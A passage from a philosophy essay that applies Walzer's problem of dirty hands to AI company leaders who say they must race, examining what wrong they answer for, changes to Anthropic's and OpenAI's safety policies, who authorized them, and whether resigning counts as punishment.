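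But if the public's sense of right and wrong were all that mattered, the punishment would not have to happen. Jeremy Bentham wrote that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as well, it would be folly or cruelty to hang him in person. Bentham was thinking of deterrence, but Primoratz applies the point to theories that value punishment mainly for satisfying the public's feelings or teaching it lessons, since a convincing show would serve those purposes too. Suppose a parliament condemns a minister and his party quietly finds him a better job the same week. Parliament has upheld the rule in public, but the minister has lost nothing, and his successor will notice that. Walzer wants the ruler to suffer for what he did and be clean afterwards, and a show can't achieve that.

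A penalty that consists only of words can still be real, however, if the leader loses something by it. Feinberg thought condemnation was painful in itself. Hanna doubts that this makes it hard treatment, since people also feel hurt when someone criticises their scholarship or their clothes. But politicians, in Walzer's account, compete for power and glory, and official disgrace takes away some of the glory, so a leader who cares a great deal about his reputation might prefer a fine.

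Duff also describes a system in which nobody forces a punishment on the offender. A court would tell him how to make amends, such as by unpaid work or a payment, and leave him to do it, with further censure if he refused. Nobody would need to ask whether he was sincere, because this would be a public ritual, and people can go through a ritual reluctantly. Duff does not recommend replacing criminal punishment with this system, partly because he expects that other kinds of coercion would take punishment's place. The system suits Walzer's ruler rather well, since nobody is likely to force a punishment on him, though somebody would still need the authority to decide what amends he must make.

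### Five tests of a real penalty

Walzer never lists the conditions that a penalty must meet, but what he praises and rejects suggests five.

1. It has a definite size and an end. If the penalty had no size, nobody could say whether it fitted the crime, and if it had no end, the leader would lose the hope of clean hands that Walzer wants him to have. Tillyris thinks that hope is an illusion, because a working politician will soon have to dirty his hands again. But someone who pays off one debt and then runs up another has still paid the first.
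2. Someone other than the offender fixes it. Otherwise he is in the position of the suffering servant. He may carry out the penalty himself, as in Duff's system, but a leader who pledges part of his fortune to charity has usually chosen both the amount and the cause.
3. It costs him some of what the act won. Walzer says that a politician cannot serve the public without also serving himself, because success brings him power and glory. If he kept all of it, he would have done well out of his crime. Walzer does not mention wealth, but it belongs on the list for the head of a company, for the same reason.
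4. It names the wrong and the people he wronged. A penalty can't confirm that an act was wrong if nobody knows which act it is for, and a company can treat an unexplained fine as a business expense. The victims, who Walzer thought might absolve the ruler, can hardly do so unless someone acknowledges that he wronged them.
5. It does not deny that the act may have been right. Walzer would honour the ruler as well as punish him. If the ruler had to say that he should have refused, this would be an ordinary punishment for a bad decision. A leader who still believed he had chosen correctly could accept it only by lying.

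The requirement that the leader give up some of what he won has the weakest support in Walzer's text. It rests mainly on his closing remark about liars. Camus's assassins, whom Walzer admires, lose their lives but have no power or wealth to give up. Some other heavy loss might do instead. But people have reason to doubt a leader who has grown rich or powerful through an act he calls necessary, and giving up some of the gains would help answer that doubt.

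Suppose the head of an AI company says in an interview that he loses sleep over the decision to keep racing. He may well be telling the truth, but nobody has decided how many bad nights would be enough, and only he knows whether he has them. He keeps his job and his shares, and some readers will admire him for having a conscience. He has not said what was wrong with the decision or whom it put in danger. His remark leaves open the possibility that racing was right, but a boast about racing would do that too. If he also said who bears the risk, and that he had wronged them by imposing it, other people could at least begin to discuss what his penalty should be.

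## What wrong would an AI leader be answering for?

Punishment has to be for a specific wrong, and a leader who says he had to race has not yet said what he did wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both made versions of this necessity claim in official documents, which are a good place to look for what the wrong might be.

### The claim in the companies' own words

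Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave, says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes Anthropic's strategy as a bet that it is better to take part and try to shape the technology than to abstain. It admits that competition, lack of time and immature science affect how well the company can treat Claude and the rest of the world, and adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

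That sentence is very close to what Walzer asks for, but the apology that follows is much narrower. Anthropic apologises to Claude, in case Claude's interests matter morally, for any costs to which the company is contributing "unnecessarily." This leaves out the costs a leader could not avoid imposing, and a leader with dirty hands owes something for those. Anthropic also doesn't apologise in this passage to the people whom the technology puts at risk.

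Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or just leave it to authoritarian states. He also thinks it reckless to go too fast, and by the time he published the essay in September 2026, he had decided that AI companies were doing so and had to slow down. He still opposed stopping. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes AI can be safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason is a claim of necessity. A leader who would build AI for its benefits even if he had no rivals can't blame all of the danger on his rivals.

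OpenAI has made room for the claim in its safety rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective." Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on its way. OpenAI was still applying the framework to its Astra model on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

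### Danger without consent

The gravest wrong that an AI leader might have to answer for is exposing people to serious danger without their consent. The people wronged would be everyone the technology can reach, including those who have never used it. Amodei's list of AI risks includes losing control of AI systems, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, but each driver poses only a small risk, traffic laws limit that risk, and most pedestrians benefit from a world with cars.

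It is less obvious that this wrong remains if racing was the better choice. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient to save her life does not wrong her, because he could not ask and she would have agreed. An AI leader looks rather like the surgeon if his racing makes everyone safer than they would otherwise be. This makes Walzer's argument harder to apply to him. Torture is just as bad for the prisoner however many bombs it helps to find, but someone exposed to a risk seems to have less to complain about when the case for exposing her is stronger.

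The wrong remains because the public, unlike an unconscious patient, can be asked. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking her wrongs her even if he saves her life. One company can't poll the world before each new model, but it can say how large it thinks the danger is and press for a decision by people with the authority to make one. An AI leader who did neither would have something to answer for, even if he was right about his rivals.

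Racing may also move the danger from some people to others while reducing the total. Suppose the careful company leads and its model causes an accident that kills a hundred people. A careless rival's model might have killed a thousand, but perhaps none of that hundred. The comparison would not answer their families' complaint. Eggert's argument applies fully in this case, since the hundred never gave up their right not to be harmed and got nothing in return.

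It is harder to say what a leader owes people he endangered but never harmed, because he has no injury to repair. They could still object that he gambled with their lives, and Walzer would presumably agree, since he denied that a good outcome absolves a ruler. But a full account of the gamble would largely answer that objection, and a heavy penalty is harder to justify than after a disaster.

### Going back on a safety promise

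Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as dropping a pledge, and quoted an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

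Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had only a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible," according to a RAND report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore recommends safety measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

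Whether this broke a promise depends partly on what the old policy meant, which commenters disputed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One conceded that an early explanation of such commitments had not explicitly mentioned a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an exception if rivals kept going. Anthropic's own account supports that commenter's reading. It now says its previous policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did.

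The people with the best complaint are those who relied on the commitment. They might include employees who joined the company because of it, customers who preferred the company for it, and officials who thought the industry could restrain itself. Most of the public had never heard of the commitment, so they could hardly have relied on it.

Anthropic has a fair reply. It had always described the policy as something it would revise, and it announced the change openly, before its models reached the higher safety levels. It also says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen." So it withdrew a promise before the time came to keep it, which is much better than quietly breaking one. Anthropic also points out that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, and chose not to.

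However, the pledge to pause was meant for the case in which Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. According to Semafor, a board member defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast." But Ulysses asked his crew to tie him up because he knew that he would want to be free once he heard the Sirens. A safety commitment likewise gives much less protection if it lapses when rivals make it hard to keep.

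If Anthropic did wrong here, the wrong remains even if the change was for the best. A man who misses a friend's wedding because he is driving an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but he still owes his friend an explanation. A company owes at least that much to the people who relied on it, and perhaps some help if they are worse off, which is a real but fairly small obligation.

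Hobbes would have denied even this debt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that moral laws always oblige people to want them to take effect, but not always to act on them. Someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others." Anthropic takes a similar position, in that it wants strict rules for everyone but will not bind itself to follow them alone. Coady replies in the same entry that Hobbes's exemption makes most sense for duties that depend on agreement. A pledge to hold back if rivals do could be such a duty, but the duty not to endanger strangers doesn't depend on agreement. So even if Hobbes could excuse a company from its promise, its leader would still have to answer for the danger.

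Under its clause, OpenAI can lower its requirements because a rival has none and still keep its word, as long as it observes its own conditions. Having warned that it might do this will not make the people exposed to the system any safer. Keeping a promise may therefore be worth little, since a leader can avoid breaking his word by promising very little.

### Speeding up the rivals

A company that releases a better model gives its competitors a reason to hurry, and they can then plead necessity too. The competitors have no complaint, because they chose to race. If anyone is wronged, it is the public, which was already in danger and now faces a greater danger from companies that this leader does not control.

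Anthropic can't easily deny that it influences its rivals. It says one success of its first scaling policy was that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Amodei describes the company's aim as a "race to the top," in which companies compete on safety. Rivals who pay attention to its safety rules presumably notice its products too. A leader who takes credit for making rivals more careful should also accept some responsibility for speeding them up, though it is hard to measure which effect is larger.

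But other people make their own decisions between his decision and the harm. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein coined the phrase "spattered hands" for something similar. She was writing about aid agencies in places such as the refugee camps in the Congo, where armed factions exploited the agencies' food and medicine. Leaving meant abandoning people who were suffering, but staying helped to prolong the fighting. Rubenstein objects to the common description of this as dirty hands, because the agencies do not intentionally do harm to prevent something worse, and it is other people's actions that soil their hands. Coady agrees that "dirty hands" is the wrong description.

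An AI leader who speeds up rivals is in a position fairly close to that of an aid agency whose food is stolen by a militia. He foresees that his rivals will hurry, doesn't want them to, and can't stop them. The comparison is imperfect because the agency does not fight, while a company at the front of the race is doing what it fears from everyone else. Still, if the leader's only fault were spurring his rivals on, it would seem harsh to punish him for what they did. An agency that knows about the thefts ought to look for ways to prevent them and tell its donors, and an AI leader could reasonably owe something similar.

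He can't describe the danger from his own company's models in the same way. Unlike the man who orders torture, he doesn't intend the harm, so this doesn't perfectly match Walzer's cases either. But he decides to build the system knowing it is dangerous, and nobody else's product is involved. Misuse falls somewhere in between. When a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the criminal commits the attack, but the company chose how well to guard against him. Withdrawing a safety promise is even more plainly the company's own act, whatever its rivals did to provoke it.

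### Three ways to deny it

A consequentialist will say that if racing had the best expected results, the leader wronged nobody. Nielsen reached the same verdict by arguing that choosing the lesser evil is not wrong. This clears only a leader who was right about the results, including his effect on rivals and the damage that withdrawing a promise does to people's trust in the next one. So a consequentialist may well condemn a lot of racing, while denying that a leader who chose correctly has anything left to answer for.

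It is a weak defence of an AI leader to say that the danger would exist anyway. If any one man in a firing squad lowered his rifle, the prisoner would still die, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody killed him. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the usual reason for joining the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. If he is right, his company's choices matter, and some of the danger that remains is due to them. He can consistently say that the total danger would be greater without him, but he would then be claiming to have chosen the lesser evil, and he would still have to answer for it.

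An absolutist also denies that the leader has dirty hands, but for the opposite reason. If morality forbids an act whatever the consequences, doing it is simply wrong and can never also be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Augustine, Aquinas and Kant among those who held such views, and gives the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as an example. That ban does not obviously cover AI leaders, who do not intend to kill anyone. To condemn them, an absolutist needs a ban on imposing certain risks, but not on every risk of death, since that would forbid driving.

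A ban on gambling with the survival of humanity is much easier to believe. If it holds without exception, necessity is no defence, even for a leader whose rivals really are worse. He should have refused and let them lead, and he deserves ordinary punishment, which would require him to admit that he chose wrongly. Many people will find it hard to accept that he must stand aside even when this makes a catastrophe more likely. But an absolutist knows that his view has this consequence, and will reply that the rivals are responsible for what they do.

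### Working to remove the necessity

The consequentialist argument and the dirty-hands argument both depend on the necessity being real. Coady demands that a leader work to change the conditions that create the necessity, which offers a way to test whether it is real. An AI leader who says he can't slow down alone should be trying to make it possible for everyone to slow down together.

Several of them were asking for this in 2026. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google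 DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

Amodei saw that competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, might be an obstacle. He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

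On 18 September four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the leaders' public agreement was an illegal deal to slow down, and that slowing down would make subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

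If the law forbade the companies to slow down together, their leaders could more plausibly claim to be trapped. But Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," not to a company that slows down on its own or asks for regulation or an exemption. So even if the plaintiffs win, an AI leader could still slow down alone, which he says would make things worse, or keep asking the government to act. Oddly, though, a victory for the plaintiffs would make the companies liable for agreeing to slow down while leaving each of them free to race.

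A leader can also ask for new conditions without giving up much. If he calls for a law that he doesn't expect anyone to pass, he can go on racing with a better conscience and a better reputation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted within days of the first essay that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. Amodei's November essay was more specific. Its principles for legislation include outside auditing, evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). OpenAI proposed shared safety thresholds and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground. It also said that it had accepted some competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before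 labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pause is better evidence of sincerity than the proposal, because OpenAI gave something up.

Anthropic's scaling policy contains another kind of effort, commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. The second commitment gives rivals some reason to be careful, since they know that Anthropic will not take advantage of their caution. But a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

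Walzer's remarks on terrorism suggest one reason to be wary of a plea like this. He doubted terrorists who said they had no alternative, because their last resort was "not last in an actual series of actions." AI leaders are not terrorists, but people can fairly ask them what they tried first. Amodei can point to years of arguing for regulation, including testimony to the US Senate in 2023. His answer is weaker for the authoritarian states he cites as rivals when he argues against a pause, because neither an American law nor an agreement among American companies would bind them.

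Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, complains that Amodei's November essay says little about international coordination. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious. The head of a company can't negotiate a treaty, and Coady's test can't require him to, but he can ask for one as publicly as Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. If China is his reason for not stopping, asking for a treaty is the effort he most needs to be seen making.

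## Can a demand made of rulers apply to the head of a company?

In the 1973 article, Walzer asks whether politicians are just like "the other entrepreneurs in an open society", who also hustle, lie and scheme. He answers that politicians differ because they claim to act on the public's behalf, rule over the public, and use or threaten violence. He thinks this is why dirty hands come up most dramatically in politics. Frontier AI leaders are entrepreneurs, so if the contrast holds, Walzer's demand for a penalty may not apply to them.

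### Acting for people, ruling them and using force

An ordinary entrepreneur serves people's interests by selling them things. A politician has causes that are supposed to benefit everyone together, and he hustles and lies for the public, "or so he claims". AI leaders make similar claims. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests ahead of his own, and an ordinary business, such as a shoe company, doesn't claim to owe humanity that duty. Euronews (2026) compared the charter with the company's new principles of April 2026 and found the promise to benefit all of humanity in both. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sounds more like a campaign speech than an advertisement when it describes a future in which most people could live more meaningful lives than they can today.

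But a company can want to benefit people without acting in their name. A drug company may sincerely hope to cure everyone's cancer without representing a single patient. A president who signs a treaty acts on behalf of the country, but an AI company that releases a model doesn't act on behalf of humanity. AI leaders, like politicians, say they are working for other people's benefit, but they have no comparable standing to speak for anyone.

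On ruling, the comparison is closer. An AI leader doesn't tax people or forbid them to do things, as Walzer's politician does. But the politician also "takes chances for our greater good" that put some people in danger, and Walzer calls politics the politician's own adventure, which those people don't always share. This description fits an AI leader well. In a November 2025 interview on *60 Minutes*, Amodei called AI "an experiment" and said that Anthropic was trying to put bumpers or guardrails on it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Altman has been blunter. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, which is the kind of judgement legislatures make when they set speed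 limits.

An AI leader could reply that he has less power than a ruler, because a government can order him to stop and he can't order anyone to do anything. That is true, but until a government gives the order, people can't escape the danger by declining to buy his product.

Walzer also thinks that politicians have, or pretend to have, a confidence in their own judgement that would be presumptuous in anyone. Hall, following Weber, considers vanity a constant threat to responsible politics, because power makes people feel that they are shaping history. People who expect their product to transform the world are probably prone to this too.

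For Finlay, however, violence ties dirty hands to politics, and an AI leader does not use violence. Violent means create a power that dominates many people besides their targets, and they often strengthen unscrupulous people. Someone who runs a business or a hospital may also have to choose between a duty and a good outcome, but Finlay sees nothing distinctively political in that. On his account, an AI leader's choice is like a hospital manager's, but with far more at stake.

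Walzer is less strict. He suspects that Weber overemphasised violence, and notes that people usually picture the dirty-handed politician as a liar rather than a murderer. The candidate in his example dirties his hands over school contracts without hurting anybody. Finlay's reasons for worrying about violence also seem to apply to some nonviolent things. A technology that endangers many bystanders, and that unscrupulous people can use for their own ends, has much the same effects as violence.

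### Dirty hands outside politics

Zaibert thinks Walzer should not have tied the problem to politics. People can act on others' behalf, be vain and be dangerous without holding any office. His hardest example is Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Nazis put in charge of the Jewish ghetto in Lodz. Rumkowski worked with the Nazis, cracked down on the ghetto's people and deported some of them to places he had reason to think were even worse. He said he did it to save as many as he could. His counterpart in Warsaw, Adam Czerniakow, killed himself when the Nazis ordered him to help deport children. Zaibert does not judge which of them acted less badly. Rumkowski had a cabinet and a police force, and he seems to have had all three features that Walzer lists. Yet Zaibert doesn't count him as a politician, since he was a prisoner with no real power against the Nazis. Zaibert points out that if anybody who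 faces such a choice counts as acting politically, then dirty hands belong to politics only by definition.

Walzer concedes that "we can get our hands dirty in private life also", and that sometimes we should. So his 1973 article does not exempt an AI leader just because he runs a company.

Walzer's later work is narrower. When he applied the test of supreme emergency to dirty hands, he wrote of "political and military leaders". He had also said that a private person may not attack innocent people to save his own life, although he thought a political community in enough danger may do so. He admitted he wasn't sure he could explain the difference. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks why a mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp couldn't plead necessity just as well as a state.

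If the restriction is right, it doesn't help an AI leader. It limits who may do wrong out of necessity, and a private person who does the same wrong without that permission is simply a wrongdoer. An AI leader who says that a reckless rival may destroy everyone, to justify racing, is claiming a permission that the later Walzer gave only to people who act for a community. If he doesn't act for one, he should expect to be blamed and not honoured.

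Hall calls the theory of dirty hands seductive because it presents leaders as brave public servants who ruin themselves for everyone else. The head of a company, who may be getting very rich, could easily come to enjoy that description of himself, which is a reason to be careful about offering him the honour.

### What an election authorises

If politicians act in the public's name, the public may share their guilt. *Dirty Hands* (Hollis, 1982) begins with the Glencoe massacre of 1692, in which government soldiers killed the MacDonalds who had housed them for two weeks. In a later book, Hollis argued that officials in a legitimate state get their authority from the people, so "When their hands get dirty, so do ours" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The political theorist Dennis Thompson went further and wrote that the official does wrong with the public's consent and "on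 our principles".

Archard (2013), in *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, also starts from the fact that a democratic public authorises its politicians. He argues from a moral division of labour, in which different roles carry different permissions and duties. The public gives some people the job of governing, with the permissions that go with it, and remains "the true author" of what they do (quoted in Nick, 2019, *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*). Archard holds that the public also limits what politicians can do in its name.

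Coady uses the example of the debt collector, who has no licence to torture debtors, to answer this argument. In the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he adds that dirty-handed acts are often illegal or contrary to the policies the leader was elected on, so it is hard to see how voters agreed to them. He also doubts that citizens share a single set of principles that Thompson can call "ours", since they disagree about such acts. Coady counts citizens as complicit if they agree that the leader should do the terrible thing. He thinks the others are not guilty, though as members of the community they may have a duty to criticise what the leader did and help repair the damage.

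Coady seems right that electing someone does not mean agreeing with everything they do. But an election does settle who gets to decide, and voters can later choose someone else. The head of a company lacks even this limited authorization, since voters neither chose him nor can replace him.

### When no one elected the leader

In the 60 Minutes interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always called for regulation. In November 2026 he wrote that his essays constantly stress the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody voted for the race to build machines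 that replace people, and that nobody would. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) thinks it is fine that no one elected Amodei. Nobody elects the heads of car companies either, but those companies have to obey safety laws that elected legislators passed. When Amodei gave his answer, Congress had not required commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, as CBS News noted. It is also hard to argue that the public has silently agreed to the race. Austin cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. A poll isn't a vote, and most of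 the people at risk are not American, but this is some evidence of what people would say if asked.

Perhaps an AI leader can't plead dirty hands. Walzer's ruler has to order the torture partly because he undertook to protect people, and they gave him that job. An AI leader whom nobody chose has no such job. If he endangers the public for its own good, he is more like a vigilante and deserves ordinary punishment.

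Walzer's demand can apply to people who were never elected, since his model of how to accept a penalty is Camus's assassins, who held no office. A hiker doesn't need a mandate to break into a locked cabin and save a stranger from freezing, but he can't plead necessity if a ranger is there with the key. A private person who does wrong to prevent something worse usually has to show that the proper authorities could not or would not act.

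The American government could act on AI, but so far it has mostly left the companies to govern themselves. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 at which President Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. So an AI leader is not taking a decision away from a government that wants to make it. By Coady's reasoning, though, a government that leaves the decision to him has not approved whatever he does. The United States also can't consent on behalf of other countries, and Görgen describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines.

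A leader who tried to get the authorities to decide and failed can therefore still plead necessity. A leader who lobbied for companies to police themselves worked to keep the authorities out of the decision, and the risks he then takes are much closer to ordinary wrongdoing.

An AI leader who can plead dirty hands might still owe more than a president would, because he commits a further wrong. Walzer's ruler wrongs the prisoner by having him tortured, but he does not wrong the voters by making the decision, since they elected him to make such decisions. An AI leader endangers people and also makes a choice for them that they never authorized him to make. This second wrong is smaller if he has openly asked a government to take the choice out of his hands, as Amodei has. Having no voters to share his guilt does not increase it, because sharing guilt does not divide it, just as two men who rob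 a bank together are each guilty of the whole robbery.

Under a similar rule in English law, someone who meddles in a trust as if he were a trustee takes on a trustee's duties, even though nobody appointed him. If the leaders of a company announce a fiduciary duty to humanity, they can hardly object when people ask them to account for their actions. For de Wijze, democracy changes the problem of dirty hands partly because politicians are specially accountable to the public. AI leaders don't face elections, so they would owe the public some other way of holding them to account.

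Other people may owe something too, since no AI leader could race without money, customers and permission. Nick holds that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she could understand what she was doing, knew or should have known where it would lead, acted voluntarily and helped to cause it. She counts as having helped if she belonged to a group that together made the difference, or if she made it more likely that others would bring the outcome about. Nick was writing about citizens and their governments, but Nick's conditions also fit the people who back an AI company.

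Investors meet these conditions fairly easily, because they chose to invest large sums after the companies' own leaders had warned of the danger. Governments that could have restrained the companies and decided not to are at least as responsible. Ordinary users are a more doubtful case. In November 2025 about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from some 300,000 businesses, according to CBS News, so one person's subscription contributed very little. An employee whose boss tells her to use the company's chatbot has hardly chosen to join the race.

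De Wijze would probably spread the responsibility more widely. Nick reports his argument that every citizen of a democracy is complicit in its leaders' dirty hands, even those who voted against them, because every citizen benefits. In the AI race, this would wrongly implicate a woman who campaigned against the race for years and then took a medicine that AI had helped to discover. Nick also describes an earlier discussion of war by Walzer, which offers a more sensible way to divide responsibility for the race. Walzer thought that in an ideal democracy, people who voted for a policy or helped to carry it out would be responsible for it, while those who opposed it would not. People who could have helped to stop it but didn't bother to vote might be responsible too.

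The leader deserves no less punishment because others share the blame, just as a bank robber is not excused by having an accomplice. But sharing the blame does make some people poor judges of his punishment. An investor who urged him to go faster should not decide how severe it is.

### Giving up the right to stay out

Walzer compares ordinary people's right to avoid positions where they might have to do terrible things to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. He says that good men will be "in no hurry to surrender it", though they sometimes have reasons to. Someone who founds an AI company that he expects to be dangerous surrenders it very deliberately. Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI before he left with six colleagues and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. According to CBS News, the founders say they hoped to make AI safer by taking a different approach. A candidate for office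 also gives up the right by choice, but he needs the approval of voters, while a founder needs only the backing of investors.

Zaibert denies that there is any such right. People may exercise a right or not as they please, just as a man may sell his car or grow a beard. Taking a position in which one may have to harm others isn't optional in that way. Zaibert also rejects the comparison with self-incrimination, because confessing a crime can be admirable, but there is very little to admire in harming people. If he is right, a founder can't present his decision as a personal sacrifice he was free to make, and has to show that his reason was good enough.

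Even if Walzer is right, the founder can surrender only his own claim to clean hands, and the people his company endangers have given up nothing. He also can't say later that he fell into the dilemma, a case Walzer explicitly leaves aside. An executive who joined a company to sell office software, and then found that it was racing to build something dangerous, could more honestly say he fell into it, at least until he decided to stay.

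## Would resigning count as accepting punishment?

An AI leader can resign without waiting for a court to ban him from his job, and he would be giving up a large part of what racing has won him. But people resign for many reasons, so resigning does not by itself mean that he accepts punishment.

### Penalty, protest and escape

A leader who resigns in protest may be admirable, but he is no longer pleading necessity, because he now thinks the company should slow down, or at least that he should have no part in what it does. A leader may instead resign to get out before an investigation or an accident catches up with him. Walzer repeats the old advice that a candidate who can't stand the heat should get out of the kitchen. That is sensible for someone who has not yet dirtied his hands, but resigning does not remove the guilt of a leader who has already put people in danger.

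If a leader means his resignation as a penalty, he says that he did wrong and whom he wronged, though he may still believe he had to act as he did. He loses the power that the wrong brought him and can't take it back whenever he likes.

Even then, it is doubtful whether he has been punished. De Wijze, following Duff, defines punishment as something a person with authority imposes on an offender, and a man who resigns imposes the penalty on himself. This puts him close to Walzer's suffering servant, though he has the advantage that everyone can see whether he has gone. But he chose the penalty, and may have done so for reasons other than the wrong he did, such as being tired of the job.

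### Lord Carrington and the Falklands

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, on 2 April 1982. Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, resigned three days later, along with two colleagues from his department (*Lord Carrington's files on the Falklands*). MercoPress (2018) noted in its obituary of him that people often cite his resignation as a rare example of an honourable ministerial departure.

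Carrington's resignation letter, which appears with the prime minister's reply in Thatcher's *Letters to & from persons leaving the Government (Atkins, Carrington, Luce)*, is less contrite than his reputation suggests. He called much of the criticism "unfounded", but he had been responsible for the policy and thought it right to go. MercoPress reports that he admitted misreading Argentina's intentions, which is admitting error more than wrongdoing. *Lord Carrington tells why he resigned* (Cross, 1982) reports that he told the BBC he had resigned because of "a great national humiliation". According to a popular story, he took the blame for his officials' failings, but someone who worked for him disputes this in *Ministerial resignations*. So even in the model case, people disagree about what the minister was answering for.

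Some of his reasons were practical. He wrote that support for the government's policy would be easier to maintain with someone else at the Foreign Office. In a private letter to Thatcher, made public in 2013, he added that if he had stayed, there would have been "continual pressure" and people would have questioned his advice. A minister who leaves because he has become a liability may also be doing penance, but that isn't obvious.

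The resignation cost him his office but did not ruin him. He became chairman of the industrial company GEC in 1983 and later of the auction house Christie's, according to the Falkland Islands Association's *Lord Carrington*, and he was secretary general of NATO from 1984 to 1988. In 1983, an official inquiry largely cleared the government of blame for the war. If that finding was right, Carrington was more like Williams's lorry driver than Walzer's ruler, because he suffered for something terrible that was not his fault.

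Carrington's example is still useful to an AI leader. He left without having to say that the policy was wrong, and the policy continued without him. Thatcher had tried hard all weekend to dissuade him, but although she lost her foreign secretary three days into a crisis, Britain still won the war.

### Can the company do without him?

An AI leader may reply that he is needed in his post. If the world is safer with his company in front than with a careless rival there, resigning as penance might harm the public. Walzer's objection to rulers who keep their hands clean gives this reply some support.

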